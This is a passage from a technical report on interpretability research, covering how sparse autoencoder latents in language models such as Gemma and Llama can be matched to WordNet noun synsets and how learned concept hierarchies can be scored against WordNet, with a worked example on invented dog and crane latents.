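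They argue that whitening causes this by pushing word vectors towards right angles with each other. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its word vectors exactly orthogonal, and any invented hierarchy would satisfy the theorem. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so this holds only approximately. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of only about ±0.02, so we should expect near-orthogonality by default.

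Nested word lists add to the effect, as Park and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Suppose all word vectors are unrelated and have squared length $D$, and a child's list has $n$ of its parent's $N$ words. Using plain means as the synset vectors,

$$v_{\text{child}}^\top v_{\text{parent}} = \frac{D}{N} = \lVert v_{\text{parent}} \rVert^2$$

so the difference between child and parent is orthogonal to the parent whatever the words mean.

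The version published in 2025 includes controls that answer part of the objection. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembeddings, which turns every list into something like a nonsense category. They also drew a separate 70 percent sample of words for each synset, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's.

| Vectors used | Cosine with complete lists | Cosine with separate 70% samples |
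|---|---|---|
| Real unembeddings | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Real unembeddings, random parent | Far from 0 | Far from 0 |

The left column supports the objectors, since shuffled words do as well as real ones, but the right column supports Park and colleagues. If the words are unrelated, separate samples should give a cosine of about −0.16 when the child has a quarter of the parent's words and −0.24 when it has half (calculated here), which matches the shuffled result. Real vectors stay near zero because the words of a synset have enough in common that both samples give nearly the same vector.

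Right angles between synset vectors are therefore poor evidence that the vectors are suitable for a mapping. The test on held-out words is more useful. A list of unrelated words like "toaster, penguin, jelly" should fail it, and a synset that fails should not have a column in the association matrix.

The algebra for unrelated words also shows how closely parent and child scores are tied. The cosine between the two vectors is

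$$\cos(v_{\text{child}}, v_{\text{parent}}) = \sqrt{\frac{n}{N}}$$

If the child has a quarter of the parent's words, the cosine similarity between their synset vectors is 0.5 even when the word vectors are random, so a latent that points exactly at the child will also score at least moderately on the parent. Park and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder may struggle to separate the vectors for animal, mammal and bird for this reason, and that animal, "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" would be easier to separate.

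A mapping could include such differences as extra candidates. Whether a latent fits one of these or an original candidate better may depend on absorption. If a general animal latent fires together with a bird latent, the bird latent needs to add only the difference. But L1 does not fire on "dog", so L2 has to supply the carnivore part too, and its decoder direction may resemble carnivore more than expected for a dog latent.

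### What word co-occurrence explains

Even the part of the geometry that survives these controls may not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchy. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces it to the tendency of words that are close together in WordNet to appear near each other in text. For a small taxonomy of organisms, the paper fits the strength of this association between words $i$ and $j$ as

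$$M_{ij} \approx 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,\text{dist}(i,j)}$$

where dist is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. Each extra step cuts the association by about 71 percent.

From this pattern alone, the theory predicts that the main directions of variation among the word vectors first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. The paper confirms this in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Across many small trees sampled from WordNet, both sets of vectors fitted the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. Word vectors built only from the fitted formula also reproduce Park and colleagues' near-zero cosines.

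The formula gives a word's grandparent and its sibling the same association because both are two steps away, but only the grandparent is an ancestor. The mapping therefore has to use the nested word lists to determine which synset is more general. Co-occurrence also links words that merely share a subject, so a latent that promotes "leash" and "kennel" could score well on dog although neither word names a kind of dog.

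### Words with several senses

A token has the same unembedding whatever it means in a given sentence. Park and colleagues' lists include every word that belongs to any descendant of a synset, so "crane" is on the lists for both bird and device. L1's four words are also on the lists for both carnivore and person. Projecting L5 onto these lists therefore cannot show whether it responds to the bird, the machine or both.

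Restricting each list to words with a single noun sense would remove most of this confusion, but the lists would lose many everyday words. The co-occurrence study requires only that a word be unambiguous within the set under study. Another option is to list each word only under its first sense, which works for "dog" but not for "crane".

Errors in the lists can also make a good match look worse. The highest-scoring latent in Bloom and Lin's tests promoted verbs ending in "-ing" but seemed to miss some tokens in the set, including "Viking" and "String", which an automatic tagger had wrongly labelled as verbs. It therefore helps to check the lowest-scoring words on a synset's list before rejecting a latent as a match.

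### Latents that read a concept and latents that promote it

As with the latent for reputation, the words that a latent promotes may not describe the inputs that activate it. In Bloom and Lin's study, one latent that scored highly on a list of boys' names promoted titles such as "Mr" along with some male names, but it seemed to fire on punctuation after "he" or "his". A hierarchy built from co-activation would place this latent according to the punctuation it fires on, while projection would assign it a synset related to men.

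We can also study a latent's inputs through the encoder, without running any text. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng compare each latent's encoder vector with the model's token embeddings and, as is usual, its decoder direction with the unembeddings. They call a latent semantic if its top tokens are similar in both spelling and embedding and its effect is concentrated on few tokens.

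| Model | Decoder with unembeddings | Encoder with embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | About 25% of latents semantic on average, with more in early and late layers than in the middle | Similar pattern |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Almost none in early layers, over 50% in the last | High in early layers, almost none after the first third |

Gemma uses the same token vectors for input and output, so the two comparisons largely agree. Llama uses separate vectors, and latents in early layers mostly recognise tokens while those in late layers mostly predict them. For early layers of such a model, researchers should project the encoder instead of the decoder.

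The percentages depend on the thresholds, which Liu and Deng took from the median latent of one layer in each model. The percentages are also only a rough guide to suitability for WordNet, because one criterion is spelling. L4's words belong together but are spelled very differently, so L4 might fail. One latent that passed promoted "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share only a few letters.

Latents that pass do affect the output as expected. Liu and Deng set each of 100 such latents per layer to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top token. In 88 to 100 percent of cases, the change was larger than for a non-semantic latent of matched size that fired at the same position. This confirms which tokens the latents promote, but does not test whether those tokens also describe the latents' inputs.

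### Projection in the middle layers

Later layers can transform the output of a middle-layer latent, so its decoder direction and the unembeddings are not strictly in the same space. The logit lens does not account for these transformations. *Query Lens* (2026) adds the latent's indirect effects through later parts of the model and combines them with the inputs that activate it. It reports coherent token sets for some latents that are uninterpretable with the logit lens. Park and colleagues' whitening is also valid only at the final layer, and they describe the geometry of internal layers as an open question.

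One solution is to estimate the synset vectors in the same layer as the latents. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, provide a method that might be adapted for this. They give the model prompts such as "Osaka is part of" and fit a linear map from its activations on the child, Osaka, to its activations for the parent, Japan:

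$$R(s) = W s + b$$

Running the map backwards from the parent gives a direction in the child's layer that represents "part of Japan". They fit a separate map for each level of the hierarchy in each of five domains, then assign each test item to the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the item's activations. The method also handles names that span several tokens, which Park and colleagues' word lists exclude.

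In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent for 72 percent of organisms and for 52 to 93 percent of items in the other domains. The obvious shortcut with a word list, averaging the activations of a parent's children, reached only 44 percent on organisms. Adding and subtracting the directions also changed the model's answer to a chosen wrong parent in 57 percent of cases for organisms. These figures cover only relations that the model already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test, so they provide little evidence about synsets it handles poorly.

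To use the method here, one would estimate such a direction for every synset and take its cosine with each decoder direction in that layer. Sakata and colleagues did not test latents, and WordNet would be harder than their data, whose hierarchies have at most four levels below the root and give each item one parent. A synset such as dog has more than one hypernym and more than one depth, so a map for one level would need a rule for which path determines a synset's depth. When the researchers applied a map from one domain to another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but success in changing the model's answers fell sharply. Covering all of WordNet's nouns would probably take many separate maps, each with its own prompts, and the method would lose much of its efficiency advantage.

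## Resolving many-to-many matches between latents and synsets

Explanations, labelled text and projection can each provide the scores for an association matrix with a row for each latent and a column for each synset. A latent's best synset is the one with the highest score in its row, and a synset's best latent is the one with the highest score in its column. Often, a latent's best synset has a different latent as its own best match.

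In the invented sample of 100,000 nouns, L2 fires on the 150 occurrences of "dog" and "dogs", and L4 on the 40 occurrences of "poodle", "beagle" and "terrier". L5 fires on 20 occurrences of "crane", 12 for the bird and 8 for the machine. Suppose the sample also contains 50 nouns for wolves and foxes, so that canine covers 250 nouns and dog covers 200. Each cell below gives the higher of two F1 scores, one computed with the synset's own words and one without them, because leaving them out raised L4's score for dog earlier but would reduce L2's to zero.

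| Latent | dog | canine | poodle | crane (bird) | crane (machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

L2's best synset is dog, but dog's best latent is L4. L5 scores well on two synsets in unrelated branches of WordNet.

### Why latents and synsets don't pair off

One cause is feature splitting. Zhang and colleagues, whose tests of written rules came up earlier, describe it as a broad latent's set of inputs, $\theta$, becoming the union of several narrower sets that barely overlap:

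$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset$$

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with no latent left for punctuation in general. In a WordNet mapping, the narrow latents may all have the same general synset as their best match, though none fits it well.

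In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries for GPT-2 small with 768 to 98,304 latents. The smallest had one latent for weekdays, while a dictionary of 49,152 had separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Splitting explains only some of what a larger dictionary adds. When they doubled the size from 768 to 1,536 latents, 879 latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled one in the smaller, and the other 657 were new.

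*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) describes a middle range of dictionary sizes in which no latent fires on a whole family of related inputs, although smaller and larger dictionaries both have such a latent. Whether a general synset has a match may therefore depend on the size of the dictionary.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, distinguishes splitting, which distributes a concept across latents, from absorption, in which a concept's latent fails to activate on some of the concept's inputs. Under absorption, the general latent therefore has low recall for its synset, as L1 does for carnivore.

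The specific latent's row changes too. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) models a general direction $d_{\text{gen}}$ and a specific direction $d_{\text{sp}}$, at right angles to each other. Where the specific feature is present, the general activation is $c$ times the specific one, so the two contributions add up to

$$h_{\text{gen}}\, d_{\text{gen}} + h_{\text{sp}}\, d_{\text{sp}} = h_{\text{sp}}\,(c\, d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}})$$

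There, a single latent pointing along $c\, d_{\text{gen}} + d_{\text{sp}}$ can replace both without changing the reconstruction. If $c = 1$, its cosine with the general direction is 0.71 instead of zero (calculated here). L2 could therefore score highly on carnivore as well as dog under the projection method.

Polysemantic latents such as L5 need more than one synset because they respond to unrelated things. Each input that activates L5 is either a bird or a machine. Latents for combinations of concepts need more than one synset because they match several concepts on the same input. A latent for red triangles, an example in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, matches both red and triangle. A mapping should record which case applies, because a red-triangle latent belongs under both of its synsets, while L5 does not belong wholly under either.

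The last cause is that WordNet lacks the concept, as with L4's dog breeds. A latent that looks polysemantic may also detect a single concept that has no name. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's proposal that a vision-model neuron that fires on cats and cars detects a shape they share. This neuron would match two synsets in WordNet, neither of which describes what it detects.

### Six rules on the same matrix

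The next table shows the results of applying six rules to the matrix. The last column gives the approximate number of steps each rule takes for $n$ latents and $m$ synsets, assuming that $n < m$ and the scores are already computed.

| Rule | L2 | L4 | L5 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best synset per latent | dog | dog | crane (bird) | $nm$ |
| Best latent per synset | canine | dog, poodle | both cranes | $nm$ |
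| One-to-one | canine | dog | crane (bird) | $n^2m$ |
| All scores of at least 0.5 | dog, canine | dog, poodle | both cranes | $nm$ |
| Weighted | dog 53%, canine 47% | dog 57%, poodle 43% | bird 57%, machine 43% | $nm$ |
| L2 and L4 merged first | dog | dog | crane (bird) | $n^2 + nm$ |

**Best synset per latent** takes the maximum of each row. It allows L2 and L4 to share dog, which describes both fairly, but it omits L5's second meaning.

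**Best latent per synset** matches each synset to the latent with the highest score in its column. Dog is matched to L4 instead of L2, and canine is matched to L2 only because no other latent fits it better. Without a minimum score, the rule also matches every synset to a latent, however poor the fit. With 16,384 latents and 82,115 noun synsets, the average latent would be matched to about five synsets.

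A method's name doesn't always show which matching rule it uses. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a "one-to-one" scheme that gives each human-annotated concept the latent with the highest F1. Two concepts can receive the same latent under this rule, so it counts here as best latent per synset.

**One-to-one matching** allows each synset at most one latent and maximises the total score. The usual method, the Hungarian algorithm, adds latents one at a time. If a new latent's best synset is taken, the algorithm finds the chain of reassignments that gives the highest total. For the sizes above, the worst case is about 22 trillion steps, compared with 1.35 billion for taking the maximum of each row (calculated here). Filtering the latents and synsets first makes the problem much smaller.

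In the example, the algorithm matches L4 to dog, which leaves L2 with canine. This gives a combined score of 1.64, compared with 1.52 for matching L2 to dog and L4 to poodle. But canine is too general for L2, which never fires on a wolf or a fox. The mistake also makes the learned link from L2 to L4 agree with WordNet, since canine is an ancestor of dog. If the sample had 130 wolves and foxes instead of 50, L2's score for canine would fall to 0.63, and the algorithm would match L2 to dog and L4 to poodle instead. The matches therefore depend on how many wolves are in the sample, even though neither latent fires on wolves.

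*SCoCCA* (2026) uses the Hungarian algorithm to name directions in the image model CLIP. It averages the embeddings of the images in each labelled class and compares each average with each learned direction. It then pairs every direction with a different class and leaves no class unused, which is possible only if there are as many directions as classes. A WordNet mapping would need to leave some synsets unused and give each latent a "none" option with a fixed score. If "none" scored 0.8 in the example, L2 would get no synset, even though its score for dog is 0.86.

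One-to-one matching has a clearer purpose when both sides are dictionaries of the same size. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) uses it to compare autoencoders trained from different random initialisations. When a latent had a more similar partner than the one it was matched with, that partner was already matched to another latent. This may reveal a duplicate when comparing two dictionaries, but one-to-one matching between latents and synsets penalises splitting, since several latents can all belong to the synset for dog.

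**A threshold** keeps every pair whose score is high enough. This keeps both of L5's meanings, but it also gives L2 both dog and canine, and canine adds nothing to dog. When one accepted synset is an ancestor of another, it is better to keep only the higher-scoring one. In the table, this leaves L2 and L4 with dog and L5 with both cranes.

**Weighted assignment** divides each latent among its synsets. The weights in the table are the scores of at least 0.5, scaled to add up to 100 percent. For L5, the shares of its activations, 60 percent bird and 40 percent machine, would be more natural weights. A link from L6, the bird latent, to L5 could then receive partial credit.

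Optimal transport is a more elaborate version that also fixes the total weight each synset receives. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* uses it to compare dictionaries. In that paper's model of splitting, the energies (mean squared activations) of the narrow latents add up to the energy of the latent they replaced. Weighting latents in proportion to their energy therefore prevents a concept from gaining influence merely by splitting into more latents. The usual approximate algorithm rescales the rows and columns in turn, taking about $nm$ steps per pass.

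**Merging latents first** treats a group of latents as one. Together, L2 and L4 fire on 190 of the 200 dog nouns and on nothing else, so their F1 for dog is 0.97, higher than either has alone. Bussmann and Leask suggest a way to find such groups across dictionaries. They link a latent in the larger dictionary to one in the smaller if their decoder directions have a cosine above 0.7, and treat each connected set as a group. They describe the cutoff as somewhat arbitrary. Chains of links can put two latents with little in common in the same group.

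Merging has a more serious drawback for a test of hierarchy, because L2 is L4's parent in the learned graph and merging them deletes the link that the comparison should test. It is safer to merge only latents with the same parent, such as separate latents for "poodle" and "Poodle", and never a parent with its child.

Mapping each latent to its best synset is probably the most suitable default. It lets several latents share a synset, doesn't assume that the two lists are similar in size, and allows a minimum score, below which latents stay unmapped. A latent whose activations are split between two unrelated synsets, like L5, can be mapped to both, with a weight for each.

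### Concepts and latents as sets of inputs

Zhang and colleagues provide a way of describing these mismatches precisely. They treat a human concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a latent $i$ as the set $N_i$ of inputs on which it fires. Two maps connect inputs and latents. The map $f$ takes a set of inputs $A$ to all the latents that fire on every one of them, and $g$ takes a set of latents $M$ to the inputs on which all of those latents fire:

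$$f(A) = \{i : A \subseteq N_i\} \qquad g(M) = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i$$

The maps fit together in the following way, which mathematicians call a Galois connection:

$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A)$$

A set of inputs $A$ lies within $g(M)$ exactly when every latent in $M$ fires on every input in $A$. Adding inputs to $A$ can only remove latents from $f(A)$, and adding latents to $M$ can only remove inputs from $g(M)$.

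Applying $f$ to a concept $C$ and then $g$ to the resulting latents gives $g(f(C))$, the smallest set containing $C$ that the dictionary can pick out by combining latents. For the bird sense of "crane", $f$ gives L5, and $g$ then gives every crane, including the machines, so the dictionary cannot isolate the bird. For the set of all 200 nouns under dog, $f$ gives no latents because neither L2 nor L4 fires on all of them, and $g$ of the empty set is the whole sample.

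A *concept lattice* contains every pair of an input set and a latent set where the latents are exactly those active on all the inputs, and the inputs are exactly those that activate all the latents. One pair is above another if its input set contains the other's. Any two pairs have a common pair below them, determined by the inputs they share, and one above them, determined by the latents they share. A pair can have several parents, as a WordNet synset can.

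The framework also explains why some synsets have no single matching latent. In an autoencoder with the ReLU activation function, each latent draws a flat boundary through the space of activations and fires on one side of it. If $X$ is the set of all inputs, one latent can separate a concept $C$ from everything else only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(X \setminus C)} = \emptyset$$

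where Conv is the convex hull, the smallest convex region containing a set, and the bar adds the region's boundary. A concept surrounded by others fails this condition, but several latents together may still enclose it. In one invented dataset, a single ReLU latent reached an F1 of 0.41 for a surrounded concept, and the inputs shared by seven latents reached 0.89. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, combining five latents raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77. Such combinations could give more synsets a match, but a learned hierarchy has links between single latents, so a combination has no place in it.

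The number of latents also limits how many synsets can each have an exact match of their own. A dictionary of 16,384 latents could match at most 20 percent of WordNet's noun synsets this way. There are about 134 million ways to choose one or two latents from that dictionary (calculated here), but most of those combinations would not pick out a useful concept.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the two directions disagree, using 12 overlapping clusters of synthetic points. They selected latents for each cluster, then checked which cluster those latents matched best. The best match was a different cluster in 80 to 83 percent of cases when the region chosen for the original cluster also contained another whole cluster, but in less than 5 percent when the original cluster lay inside another cluster's region. If latents for words behave similarly, row and column assignments will conflict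 most for general synsets.

### First letters as a test

Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on a language model, using the 26 initial letters as concepts and 168,964 single-token items from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary as inputs. Spelling is far from WordNet's subject, but the correct label is known for every token.

Requiring a latent to fire on every token of a concept is too strict for real data, so they required only 70 percent. Taking the inputs shared by all qualifying latents still worked badly, because for 84 percent of letters in TopK dictionaries and 99 percent in ReLU dictionaries, the shared inputs did not contain most of the letter's tokens. They instead used the smallest qualifying latent, as in the earlier letter tests, and called it the concept's *node*. In the invented sample, this rule matches dog to L2, which fires on 75 percent of the dog nouns, whereas matching by F1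 gave L4.

The node nearly equalled the letter in only 5 percent of the 936 cases (26 letters in each of 36 dictionaries), meaning that it contained at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens and at least 70 percent of its own tokens began with the letter. In 55 percent of cases, the node contained almost all of the letter's tokens but typically had 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so these latents seem to represent roughly "this letter near the start".

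The choice of rule doesn't explain the mismatch. When Zhang and colleagues chose the latent with the highest F1 instead, they again found a near-exact match in only 5 percent of cases. If the dictionary has no latent for a synset, even the best match will be poor, whichever assignment rule is used.

The form of the mismatch depends strongly on how many latents can fire at once. The next table compares three TopK dictionaries of about 65,000 latents. The parent is a latent for a letter, and a child is any other latent with at least half of its tokens beginning with that letter.

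| | 40 latents per token | 160 latents per token | 640 latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parent fires when a child does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Share of the letter's tokens on which only a child fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
| Letters for which the parent fires on at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |
| Parent's precision for its letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Parent's F1 for its letter | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

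With 40 latents per token, absorption is common, so a co-activation test would miss many parent-child links. With 160, the parent nearly always fires with the child, as a hierarchy requires. With 640, the parent fires on most tokens for about nine different letters, so it no longer represents a single letter. A comparison with WordNet should report the dictionary's sparsity and, if possible, repeat the mapping at more than one sparsity level. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites related work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found mixed-up latents at both extremes and concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few latents to fire.

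The review also cautions that published absorption rates, which average up to about 0.35 in some dictionaries, depend on three thresholds set by hand. Zhang and colleagues found that absorption explained only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's node missed. Many of the missed tokens were non-English words whose first letter the model represents only weakly. Diagnosing absorption therefore requires both low recall for a synset and evidence that another latent fires in the general latent's place.

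That other latent may not be a true child. In one dictionary, the latent for *s* missed 682 test tokens, and a latent for the sequence "st" absorbed 306 of them. But the "st" latent also fires on "estanding" and "RestController", and only 56 percent of its tokens begin with *s*. None of 7,067 absorbing latents had at least 70 percent of its tokens inside the parent's set. By analogy, the latent that fires in place of L1 on "dog" might respond to pets in general, including goldfish, and its correct synset would then not lie under carnivore.

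### Mapping 1,628 human concepts

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues extended the mapping from letters to 1,628 concepts. Most were prefixes and other spelling patterns, but 16 were word lists, such as weekdays, months, animals and colours. A few broader groups, such as time, contained several of the lists. Whenever one concept contained another, the researchers checked whether the corresponding nodes were nested in the same way.

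| Pairs of concepts | Nested | Same node | Neither node contains the other | Larger concept has no node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 58,104 pairs | 0.8% | 39.4% | 29.3% | 30.1% |
| Word list inside a group, such as weekdays inside time | 12.4% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| Random words from the same group | 0.8% | 79.0% | 13.4% | 6.6% |

The remaining pairs were nested in reverse order. Fewer than 1 percent of pairs kept their order as two distinct nodes. When both concepts had the same node, the dictionary had no separate latent that met the 70 percent requirement for the smaller concept.

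When neither node contained the other, the cause was often systematic. For example, the prefix "tw" falls under the letter *t*, but its tokens also activate the latent for "*w* near the start". In one dictionary, that latent was smaller than the one for *t*, so it became the node for "tw".

The second row is the closest to WordNet, and it differs from the random control in both directions. Weekdays and similar lists have their own latents far more often than random sets of words do, but those latents usually lie outside the node for the broader group. If nouns in WordNet behave the same way, a dictionary could have good latents for specific synsets and still preserve few of WordNet's links. This evidence is thin because each dictionary has only 11 list-group pairs, tested on single tokens without context.

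Mapping each concept to its node and back again returned the original concept only 0.3 percent of the time. It returned a broader concept 37.5 percent of the time and never a narrower one, which suggests that such a mapping would lean towards synsets that are too general.

The rule for assigning latents to synsets can affect whether a hierarchy appears. When Zhang and colleagues matched each prefix to the latent with the highest F1, the chosen latents covered only about 15 percent of the prefix's tokens. The latents for a prefix and for its letter were then unrelated in 78 to 89 percent of cases, and the hierarchy seemed to disappear. F1 is a reasonable score for finding a latent's best synset, but the latent with the highest F1 for a synset may cover too little of it to show where the synset belongs in the hierarchy.

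These results come from starting with human concepts and measuring how many of the relations between them survived in the dictionary, whereas the pipeline in the six-latent example starts with learned links and measures how many of them WordNet contains. A dictionary that learns only a few links, all of them correct, can do poorly on the first test and well on the second. Zhang and colleagues' hypernym-pair test, which starts from the latents, did give better results.

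### Training one latent per concept

A researcher could avoid the assignment problem by deciding in advance what some latents mean. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary autoencoder and then continue training it with labelled examples. They reserve one latent for each concept in a fixed list and leave 10,000 or 100,000 others free to reconstruct the remaining information. Their concepts are relations between entities, such as birth city and employer.

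The second stage adds three terms to the usual objective. The most important one binds concepts to latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \text{CE}\big(\text{softmax}(z_{\text{concept}}),\, y\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{concept}}$ contains the activations of the reserved latents, $y$ is the correct concept, and CE is the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is small when the latent reserved for $y$ is much more active than the other reserved latents. A second term discourages the free latents from carrying the same information, and a third trains the reserved latents to help predict the answer to the question.

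With six relations and GPT-2, the most active reserved latent at layer 6 was the correct one for every test question and for 91 percent of questions with unfamiliar wording. At layer 0, it was correct for only 24 percent of test questions, not far above the 17 percent expected by chance. Without the binding term, accuracy at layer 6 fell to chance. When Yang and colleagues added the decoder direction of a different relation's latent, the model gave that relation's answer in 85 percent of cases.

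The AlignSAE paper also reports that each concept is concentrated in about one latent, compared with hundreds or thousands in a standard autoencoder. But for AlignSAE, the formula counts only the reserved latents, so the figure could never exceed six. The accuracy on unfamiliar questions is better evidence that the binding worked.

If someone trained such latents for synsets, the association matrix would need no resolving, because each reserved latent would have its synset from the start. But the comparison would no longer provide evidence, as it does with an ordinary dictionary, that the autoencoder separated concepts without supervision. A reserved latent for carnivore would show only that the model's activations contain enough information to predict the label. Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one mapping is a product of supervised training and need not reflect how the model organises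 its own concepts.

The links would need even more care, because the binding term assumes one correct concept per input and trains the other reserved latents to stay inactive. For an input about a poodle, the latents for poodle, dog and carnivore would compete, and a co-activation test might find no links among them. Scoring each latent separately would solve this, since all three could then be correct. But if the training labels also marked every poodle as a dog and a carnivore, the three latents would fire together because the labels came from WordNet. A high agreement score would then measure how well the autoencoder had learned WordNet's hierarchy from its training data.

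Scale is another obstacle. The main experiments used 6 and 20 relations, and a preliminary test used 91. Even the 593 noun synsets that Park and colleagues kept would require several times as many reserved latents, many of them nested.

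## How mapping errors change the agreement score

Any rule for assigning synsets will get some wrong, so the agreement score reflects errors in the mapping as well as errors in the hierarchy. A wrong synset usually makes a correct link look false, but it can also make a false link look correct. Some common ways of assigning synsets make the second error more likely.

### Scores for comparing two hierarchies

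The strictest scores count only direct links. *Direct-edge precision* is the share of learned links whose parent synset is a direct hypernym of the child synset. *Direct-edge recall* is calculated over all pairs of mapped latents whose synsets are directly linked in WordNet, and is the share of those pairs that are also directly linked in the learned hierarchy.

The ancestor versions accept any number of steps. If $E$ is the set of learned links with a synset at both ends, then

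$$P_{\text{anc}} = \frac{\text{links } (p,c) \text{ in } E \text{ where } s(p) \text{ is an ancestor of } s(c)}{\text{all links in } E}$$

$$R_{\text{anc}} = \frac{\text{pairs } (i,j) \text{ where } s(i) \text{ is an ancestor of } s(j) \text{ and a learned path leads from } i \text{ down to } j}{\text{pairs } (i,j) \text{ where } s(i) \text{ is an ancestor of } s(j)}$$

*Wu-Palmer similarity* gives partial credit for synsets that are close together. If $h$ is the lowest common hypernym of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and entity has a depth of 1, it is

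$$\text{WP}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth}(h)}{\text{depth}(s_1) + \text{depth}(s_2)}$$

In their work on semantic parsing, Zhang and colleagues illustrate synset similarity with the word "hobby", which can mean a spare-time activity or a small falcon. The bird sense has a similarity of 0.963 with the synset falcon and 0.087 with the spare-time activity. One could score a hierarchy by averaging this similarity over its links.

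A fourth score uses every pair of latents, linked or not. It correlates the number of steps between two latents in the learned hierarchy with the number of steps between their synsets in WordNet. Grandien and colleagues computed a related correlation within their own graphs, between the depth of two latents' lowest common ancestor and the similarity of the images that activate them. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 across five types of autoencoder. This correlation needs no synsets because both quantities come from the latents.

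### Scoring the six-latent example

The four learned links in the example run from L1 to L2, L1 to L3, L2 to L4 and L6 to L5. Suppose L1 maps to carnivore, L2 and L4 to dog, L3 to cat, L6 to bird, and L5 to one of the two cranes. The next table gives every score for each choice of crane (calculated for this report, with depths measured along the longest path).

| Score | L5 as the bird | L5 as the machine |
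|---|---|---|
| Direct-edge precision | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Ancestor precision, dog-to-dog link counted as wrong | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Ancestor precision, dog-to-dog link dropped | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Ancestor recall | 4/4 | 3/3 |
| Average Wu-Palmer similarity | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.88 | 0.58 |

Direct-edge precision is zero because carnivore is two steps above dog and cat, and bird is three steps above the crane. The example has no latents for canine or feline, so the learned hierarchy could not have included those steps. One remedy is to ignore unmapped synsets and treat carnivore as the direct hypernym of dog. But then a mapping error on one latent can affect the scoring of links between others. If an unrelated latent were wrongly mapped to canine, the link from carnivore to dog would again be counted as wrong.

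Ancestor precision ranges from 50 to 100 percent for the same four links. Dropping the dog-to-dog link is reasonable if the mapping cannot distinguish dogs from dog breeds, but the number of dropped ties should then appear next to the score.

Ancestor recall stays at 100 percent when L5 maps to the machine synset, because bird is not an ancestor of that synset and the pair no longer counts among the relations the hierarchy should contain. High recall among mapped latents is therefore not evidence that the mapping is correct.

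The average Wu-Palmer similarity falls only slightly, because bird and the machine sense of crane still have a similarity of 0.42 through their common hypernym, whole. The measure also ignores direction, so a link from dog to carnivore would score the same as one from carnivore to dog. A false link from dog to cat would score 0.86, almost the same as the correct link from bird to crane (0.87). Wu-Palmer similarity is more useful for measuring how far an assigned synset is from the right one.

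Computing the correlation requires an extra node above L1 and L6, since no learned path connects them. Grandien and colleagues also added an artificial root to their graphs. Changing L5's synset alters 5 of the 15 distances and lowers the correlation by a third.

### Separating wrong words from wrong links

Researchers in ontology learning, which builds concept hierarchies automatically from text, face a similar problem. A learned hierarchy may contain the wrong words or put the right words in the wrong places, so researchers often score these two kinds of error separately.

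*SemEval-2015 Task 17* (Bordea, Buitelaar and colleagues, 2015) describes a competition in which six teams arranged given lists of terms into hierarchies. One set of reference hierarchies came from WordNet. The organisers measured *vertex coverage*, the share of reference terms in a team's hierarchy, separately from edge precision and recall. Because they provided the terms, a program could compare a team's link from "pasta" to "linguine" with the reference by spelling alone. Latents have no such names, so they can't be matched this way. Coverage also wouldn't show that L5 has the wrong synset, since both crane synsets are in WordNet.

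*SemEval-2016 Task 13* (Bordea, Lefever and Buitelaar, 2016) describes a second competition, which added Dutch, French and Italian. Its reference data contains an unintended example of mapping error. Linguists translated the English terms, and a program substituted the translations into the hierarchy without changing the links. This introduced four loops into the Italian version of WordNet's food hierarchy, which had none in English. In one loop, "cibo" (food) and "vitto" (fare) each ended up above the other because they are nearly synonyms in Italian.

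Supplying the terms also doesn't specify their senses. Bordea and colleagues suggested that later competitions examine how word ambiguity affects the results. *Gold standard based evaluation of ontology learning techniques* (Sfar, Chaibi and colleagues, 2016) includes disambiguation in the scoring to avoid problems with earlier versions of precision and recall. *A Semantic Approach for Extracting Domain Taxonomies from Text* disambiguates the terms before building the hierarchy.

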